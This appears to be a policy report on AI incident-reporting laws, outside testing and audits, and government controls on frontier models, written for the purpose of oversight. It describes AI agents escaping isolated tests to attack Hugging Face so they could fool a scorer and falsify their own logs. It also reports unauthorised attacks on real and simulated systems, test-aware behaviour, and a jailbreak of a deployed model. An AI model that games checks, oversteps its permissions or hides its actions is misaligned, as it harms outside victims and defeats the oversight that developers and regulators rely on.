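|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Almost certainly not |
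| RAISE Act, New York (law, effective 1 January 2027) | Safety incidents linked to catastrophic harm | 72 hours, to a state office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Probably not |
| EU AI Act (in force) and its Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the Code; to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably, within 5 or 15 days |
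| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Evasion of oversight; theft of weights; dangerous abilities, including self-improvement | 7 days, to the Commerce Department | None in Moran's announcement | Arguably |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill) | Safety incidents | None in Saxena's account | None in Saxena's account | Depends on the definition of an incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (bill) | Covered incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to others | 15 days, to the Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Only if the model was on offer and not under test |

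The table covers only incident reports. Unlike SB 53, Moran's bill would require developers to report what a model can do as well as what it has done. If a test showed that a model could attack a power grid, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days. Under SB 53, the same finding might appear only as a summary in the document released with the model.

The two bills that carry Moran's name also differ in how the government would use a report. His own bill, as he announced it, would mainly keep the government informed. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could respond to an incident by ordering a slowdown or shutdown. This power gives the report a clear use, but it also gives a developer a much stronger reason to decide that an event falls outside the definition.

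### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. To compare the six regimes, this section assumes that each applied to OpenAI's conduct in Australia.

Under SB 53, OpenAI would almost certainly have had nothing to report. Opening files does not injure anyone, and the event was far below the scale of a catastrophe. It could plausibly have been reportable only under the clause on deception, which would require the agent to have deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's law probably would not have required a report either, since CSIS found that all the current state measures it examined define catastrophic risk by high casualties or damages.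 If the event did count under New York's law, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

The EU's rules are broader. If the files held patients' details, opening them could breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and the Code of Practice allows 15 days to report such a breach. The incident may be better described as a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the Code allows five days. Moran's bill is harder to apply. An agent that breaks into a health portal has arguably shown an ability to attack critical infrastructure or escaped human oversight, but the Commerce Department would first have to decide what those categories cover.

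The Kill Switch Act would cover the event only if OpenAI was offering the system to others and the agent was not in a structured test. Neither condition seems likely to have been met. TVN24's Polish report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* lists OpenAI's intrusions into Australian and US government sites among the acts of models that companies were training. Whether the FRONTIER Act would cover the event depends on how the bill defines a safety incident. Saxena describes the bill as aimed at catastrophic risk, so it may use a definition like California's, which would exclude the event.

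The deadlines run from the developer's discovery, so the exact day in August matters:

- If OpenAI learned of the event on 31 August, the last possible day, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September, a five-day deadline on 5 September and a seven-day deadline on 7 September. Its notice on 10 September would have missed all of these.
- A 15-day deadline would have expired on 15 September. The notice would have met a 15-day deadline if OpenAI had learned of the event on or after 26 August, but not if it had learned earlier.

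Stricter deadlines would therefore have saved some time, but only after August began. At least 44 days passed between the event and its discovery, and none of these deadlines would have shortened that period. Even if a report had been filed on time, somebody would still have had to warn the people running the portal, because incident reports go to an emergency office under SB 53 and would go to federal departments under Moran's bill and the Kill Switch Act.

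### What Clayton's task force has said

The Trump administration took up incident reporting in October, after Anthropic disclosed similar events. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had told one of its models to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

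On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded in a statement to Axios. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement called notification and repair a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. TVN24 adds that the task force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, and demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and the bodies affected. The demand for openness goes further than SB 53, which does not require a developer to tell the victim of an incident.

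The original Axios story, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), used the word "mandate" in its headline. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) more cautiously described a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The cautious reading seems right, because a statement to the press does not create a legal duty. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton cited the visa applications on 17 October as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the 9 October statement had not already created an enforceable duty.

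Clayton has been firmer about who is to blame, saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also said he wanted companies to speak candidly with the government and did not want to hold back development. On 16 October he told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

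The task force assigned Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, to design ways for developers to send the government early warnings and regular notices of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to make its recommendations. David Sacks, who argued against the May draft of Trump's order, will lead its study of risks.

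Meanwhile, the clearest American definition of a control incident is in voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published on incidents that happen while developers train and test AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's limits or oversight. According to Hoefer, such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The visa applications appear to fit this definition, as does the Medicare event if nobody had told the agent to open the files.

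### Where reporting breaks down

Several of the recent incidents began in tests, which some definitions of an incident exclude. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not cover that breach, because it excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

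Some exclusion for testing is sensible because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and if every success counted as an incident, the developers that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports and look the most dangerous. But an exclusion can depend on where an event's effects occurred rather than where it began. It could then exempt a model's attack on a simulated company but not an attack on a real one, which affects people outside the test whatever the developer intended. SB 53's exclusion is narrower than the Kill Switch Act's, as it applies only to deception in a test designed to elicit that deception. The recent incidents fall outside California's law mainly because it requires injury or catastrophe. None of the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes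 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). California's yearly summaries could therefore be nearly empty even as the number of incidents grows.

Developers also cannot report what they have not noticed. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to Philadelphia in July, but the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay, and much of the delay in the Medicare case, came before detection. The first visa application dates from May, and Anthropic told the State Department about it on 8 October. A deadline that runs from discovery is fair to an honest company, but it gives a careless one no reason to look harder, since a developer that rarely checks its logs will have fewer incidents to report.

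A reporting law could instead require the checking. Under the federal guidance, developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause before systems resume operation. A law could also give someone else a duty to report, so that the developer is not the only one deciding whether to report a danger. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent dangers within 72 hours.

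A broader trigger catches more events, but it also produces more reports that turn out not to matter. The federal guidance covers near-misses as well as incidents, and Hoefer argues that near-misses are valuable because they can show what nearly fails again and again. He cites work from GovAI, a think tank, that also recommends reporting them. But the volume could be large. If five developers each filed ten near-misses a week, officials would receive 2,600 reports a year. If each report took half a day to read and follow up, the work would occupy about six people full time, and a serious warning could easily go unread. Moran's bill leaves this problem to the Commerce Department, which would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers, academics and security officials.

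The recipients probably lack such people. California sends its reports to an office that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires the office to review reports but not to hire anyone who understands how a model might deceive its developer. At the federal level, the work risks being scattered. Moran's bill would send reports to Commerce, and the Kill Switch Act would send them to Homeland Security. Michael is designing a third channel, and the voluntary guidance already offers others to NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. If all of these went ahead, one escaped agent could lead to reports to several offices, none of which would necessarily see the whole pattern.

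Even a well-staffed office depends on the developer's candour. In a good incident report, the developer explains what failed, when it found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that those details would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The federal task force has not yet resolved this conflict. It wants early and candid warnings through Michael's committee, but FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson leads another of its committees, on law enforcement and responsibility. Before letting engineers write freely, a company's lawyers will probably want to know whether the first committee shares its reports with the second.

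## Tests and audits by outsiders

An outside examiner can find things that a developer has missed or would rather not report. But some outsiders are government scientists and others are consultants the developer pays, so knowing only that an examiner is an outsider is little help in deciding how far to trust the result.

### Five checks

Five questions help to show how independent an examiner's evidence is:

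1. Who pays the examiner? Someone who hopes the developer will hire them again has a reason to be gentle.
2. Who chooses the questions? A developer can get an honest but flattering answer by allowing only an easy question.
3. What access does the examiner get? The public version of a model shows what users encounter. Measuring what the model can do takes a version with its safeguards off, and explaining an incident takes the developer's logs.
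4. Who may publish? If the developer can withhold a finding, nobody else can act on it.
5. Can the developer stop the work? If so, the examiner has to think about keeping the developer's goodwill.

The table applies these checks to five kinds of examiner. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models, and METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company, close to its staff and systems.

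| Examiner | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Access | Who may publish | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US taxpayers | CAISI, in consultation with the developer | Early access by agreement | CAISI, within any nondisclosure terms | Yes, before release |
| UK AISI | UK taxpayers | UK AISI | Early access by agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | UK AISI | Yes, before release |
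| METR | Not the developer, apart from free computing credits | Negotiated | Negotiated | METR, sometimes after the developer's redactions | Yes |
| Hired auditor | The developer | Set by contract or law | Set by contract or law | Usually the client | Yes, unless a law requires the audit |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the arrangement | Negotiated | Potentially the deepest | Negotiated | Yes, by ending the placement |

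Neither government body can make a developer hand over an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. A developer can no longer refuse testing once it lets anyone download the model. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks, according to AISI. The US government therefore needs permission to examine an unreleased American model but not a downloadable Chinese one.

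CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, shows what outside testers can find with a developer's permission. CAISI had early access to the product and kept testing it after release. It found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless, but after further analysis it built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. This account comes from OpenAI, which presented the work as a successful collaboration, so it is better evidence of CAISI's skill than of its freedom to publish something a developer dislikes.

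### A pre-release test from start to finish

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its public release under a voluntary arrangement with the company. The testers ran the model with its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, switched off.

UK AISI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the defined scope of a security task. It ran the task repeatedly in a simulation it had built, so that the model could not reach live systems, and tested two older OpenAI models for comparison. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

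Unclear instructions could have explained GPT-6 Astra's behavior, so UK AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The model still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

The testers also read the transcripts, which made the result harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to do what it thought best. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. OpenAI's defenders could argue that the testers had left the decision to the model, while critics could answer that a model with good judgement would not have attacked. The 29.2% figure can't settle this disagreement, but the transcripts make it possible to debate.

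OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the release on 3 September. UK AISI published its findings 25 days later, on 28 September. A pre-release test can therefore inform the developer and the government before a launch but the public only afterwards.

This test does well on the first four checks. The British government paid for it, and UK AISI chose the question, had a version of the model without the usual filters, and published an unwelcome result under its own name. The test fails only the fifth check, because OpenAI could have declined to provide the model.

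### The 32-step network attack

UK AISI also measures how capable models are when it tells them to attack. An attack on its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at the test, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The model was the first to finish the test, which it did in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

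A month later UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do better by at least this much nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, which the April version had failed to finish, in three of ten attempts, so the improvement was probably real.

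The network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

UK AISI responded by spending five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

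UK AISI published these results on 1 December with a long list of caveats, including a mistake of its own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack. A developer's opponents and supporters can both cite caveats from the list, which is a good sign in a government report.

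### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on agents that it meant to keep offline and isolated from each other. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the site as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack peaked, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

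OpenAI then invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Of the well-documented cases, this is the closest to embedded evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated.

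An examiner who depends on the developer for documents has to consider which ones might be missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI shared a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that its set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on their main message board.

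METR found that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some of their test problems were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without the attack. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small, successful trials of this in about 7% of the transcripts.

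OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day. The company admits that an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance.

OpenAI and METR emphasize different reasons for the agents' behavior. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer, which METR emphasizes most. The difference matters for regulation because blocking internet access would stop a model from looking up answers online, but a model that falsifies records threatens the monitoring that developers rely on.

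A reader with both accounts can also compare their figures. OpenAI writes that before the incident its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 test problems, or 22%. METR cites the test designers' estimate that 30% to 40% of the problems are impossible to solve in the intended way. If both figures are right, OpenAI's models had already produced correct answers to at least about 70 of the impossible problems, presumably by unintended means. The designers' estimate may be too high. OpenAI could check this, but a regulator with only OpenAI's account would not have known to ask.

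METR's investigation still left a lot unchecked. OpenAI chose the period under review, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI says that between then and 19 July, the agents turned back to its internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The agreed scope also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation and its plans for repair. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. On these matters the public relies mostly on OpenAI's account, including its statement that outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its findings.

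OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that, except where it says so, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also says in a footnote that it knew its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but the footnote shows that refusing a fee does not make an examiner fully independent, because it can still depend on the developer for access.

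According to The Decoder, METR wants to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for a thorough investigation. At OpenAI it got the interviews and most of the transcripts. Hugging Face was independent in a different way because, as the victim, it needed nobody's permission to publish a technical account based on evidence from its own systems. However, it could see only its own side of the attack.

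### Why outside tests can mislead

People can disagree about what a measurement means even when the examiner is free to publish it. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The horizon is longer if those attempts count as successes rather than failures.

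The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest, and neither is simply wrong. A business that wants honest work from the model should care more about a figure that gives no credit for cheating, while a security official may care more about what the model achieves by any means. If a law applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be covered under two of the scoring methods and exempt under the third. UK AISI has met the same problem, reporting in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

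Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which UK AISI names as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra result. A model might behave well because it suspects it is being watched, or attack more freely because it has worked out that the victims aren't real, so the direction of the error is uncertain. A test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. OpenAI accepts this in its system card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

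Real incidents give some reason to take the bad results seriously, and one happened during UK AISI's own testing. On 28 July the institute ran a cyber exercise 122 times across several models. In ten runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 events to GPT-5.6 Sol.

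UK AISI had told the agents which systems were off limits, but had also given them internet access and disabled the OpenAI model's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying ability. The access that makes a test informative can also make it dangerous. A government that demands such access needs containment at least as good as the developer's, and the Hugging Face breach suggests that the developer's may not be good enough either.

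Outside examiners are short of people to do all this work. METR's three investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found several errors in the AI agents' analysis and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

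Government testers face a similar shortage. Finding specialists who can spend months building a test and then interpret the results can be harder than paying for computing, since a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. Even after that work, a new model may beat the test on its first attempt. A small staff also has to choose which models to examine. OpenAI's proposal to make CAISI evaluations compulsory only once CAISI has enough staff implies that it does not yet have enough.

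### The White House accord and Illinois's audits

Private auditors could take on some of this work. An external audit checks whether a developer does what it has promised or what the law requires. It differs from a test of what a model can do. An auditor might truthfully report that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is poor.

The accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on audits of this kind. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026) and report to the board committee.

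On the five checks, the accord does poorly:

- The company hires and presumably pays the auditor.
- The accord sets the broad question, but the companies will meet to establish the standards.
- The four commitments do not guarantee the auditor any particular access.
- They do not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government.
- A company can abandon the arrangement without legal penalty, because the accord is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

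The audits could still be useful. An auditor may tell a board committee things that executives would have withheld, and an auditor with a reputation to protect may refuse to approve bad controls. But a legislator deciding whether to regulate would learn little from an audit that only the company's directors had read.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

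The auditors are therefore due to start up to a month before the minimum standards exist. They could spend that month learning how the company works. But if they help to write the standards, they will later be checking their own work. It would also help if the six companies adopted the same standards, since otherwise a favourable audit could mean something different at each company.

States are also starting to regulate audits. In October, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This may keep out incompetent auditors, but a well-qualified auditor can still fear losing a client.

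Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require developers to undergo audits from 2028. This changes the answer to the fifth check, because a developer that called off a required audit would be breaking the law. The requirement alone does not change the answer to the first check, because each developer can shop around for a sympathetic auditor unless a state pays for the audits or assigns the auditors. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors must disclose and to whom. Illinois has until 2028 to work out these details, although federal preemption could cancel the requirement before the first audit.

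## How a finding becomes a control, and which should come first

A test result restricts nobody until a government decides how bad a result must be to trigger a duty, and what that duty is. Suppose officials test each new model on 100 hacking tasks, and a law delays the release of any model that completes at least 60. The score is the measurement, 60 is the threshold and the delay is the duty. The control can fail if the tasks are unlike real attacks, the threshold is too high or too low, or the delay does nothing to reduce the danger.

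### From measurement to threshold to duty

Some thresholds are easy to check but reveal little about danger. SB 53 uses a developer's revenue to decide which companies count as large, and the EU's AI Act uses computing power to identify the most powerful models. A threshold based on ability is closer to what a government cares about, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether it meets the threshold. The result can also depend on the scoring method, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

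*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends crude thresholds when the duty they trigger is light. If a computing-power threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, a duty to register it means some needless paperwork for the developer, while a duty to withhold it keeps a useful product off the market. A government therefore needs a much more accurate threshold to impose a control than to require a report.

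Trump's June 2026 order sets its threshold by a model's ability to hack. Under the Federal Register text, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that determination after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

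The order attaches very few consequences to the label. A developer with a covered model may choose whether to offer the government up to 30 days of early access. The order also uses the label for defence, directing the federal cybersecurity agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain covered models where appropriate.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that the label is compulsory. In a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quotes, he complained that the NSA applies it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about the text, although a developer can ask in advance whether a model will be covered. The practical harm is less clear, because Koopman accepts that a company can decline the programme after receiving the label.

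The threshold is secret too, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy prevents developers from training their models to do well or badly on the test, and attackers from using it as a guide. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. But the order does not classify the voluntary framework built around the benchmark, as Axios notes, and as of August the White House still had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the threshold covers, or why.

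### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration limited the release of a frontier model for the first time, without using the benchmark or the framework. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive work.

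Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that day. Amazon also shared a report with officials, and at least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

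An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

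The government gave Anthropic very little evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter without specifics and "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. The company believed the directive was based on a report it had seen, but it had to infer this. It passed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

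*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) makes the same argument in more detail. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit, even its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the directive removed a product but left the same capabilities available in other models.

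These comparisons come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Its 12 June statement described the findings only as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and didn't mention the exploit code, which appears in the later account. The omission may not matter, given what the other models could do, but it is a small example of why a government shouldn't have to rely on the developer's description of a flaw.

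Officials had other reasons for concern. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the suspension by fixing the problem or pausing access. Herrera and Nolan also relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, but the company later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted the directive without being the main reason for it, in which case disproving the report would not have been enough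 to get the models back.

### How the suspension ended

By 16 June the first talks in Washington had ended without a deal. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

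Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), relying on the Financial Times, reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the ban cited Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

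CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the government had a reason from its own testers to doubt that the suspension was necessary. However, the public knows of CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

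| | June order | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | Amazon's report of a jailbreak |
| Threshold | Classified level, which the NSA's director determines | None in advance; an official later spoke of "Mythos level" |
| What the developer learns | Assessments "as appropriate" | Verbal evidence and a letter without specifics |
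| Duty | None; the developer may offer up to 30 days' access | Government approval before any foreign national's use |

The order contains a threshold but attaches no duty to it. The directive did impose a duty, but on the basis of no known threshold. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. A company could conclude that its next model might need permission, but it would not know how to measure whether it did.

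Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the coming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". David Sacks had feared that the voluntary framework would lead to such a regime, but it came from export law, which the order's clause against licensing does not cover. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design export-control powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

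The order's benchmark might not have settled the dispute even if it had existed in June. The order describes a benchmark that measures what a model can do, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities, and the dispute was over how easily a user could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easy the technique is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first measure. A government could attach duties to such a scale, though it would want somebody other than the developers to check the scores.

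### The case for waiting, and the evidence dilemma

The suspension is awkward for anyone who wants governments to act early on thin evidence. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. They lost it for 18 days because of a jailbreak that, in the company's tests, gave attackers nothing new. People who want evidence first can reasonably say that a published test and a known threshold would have led to a narrower response or none.

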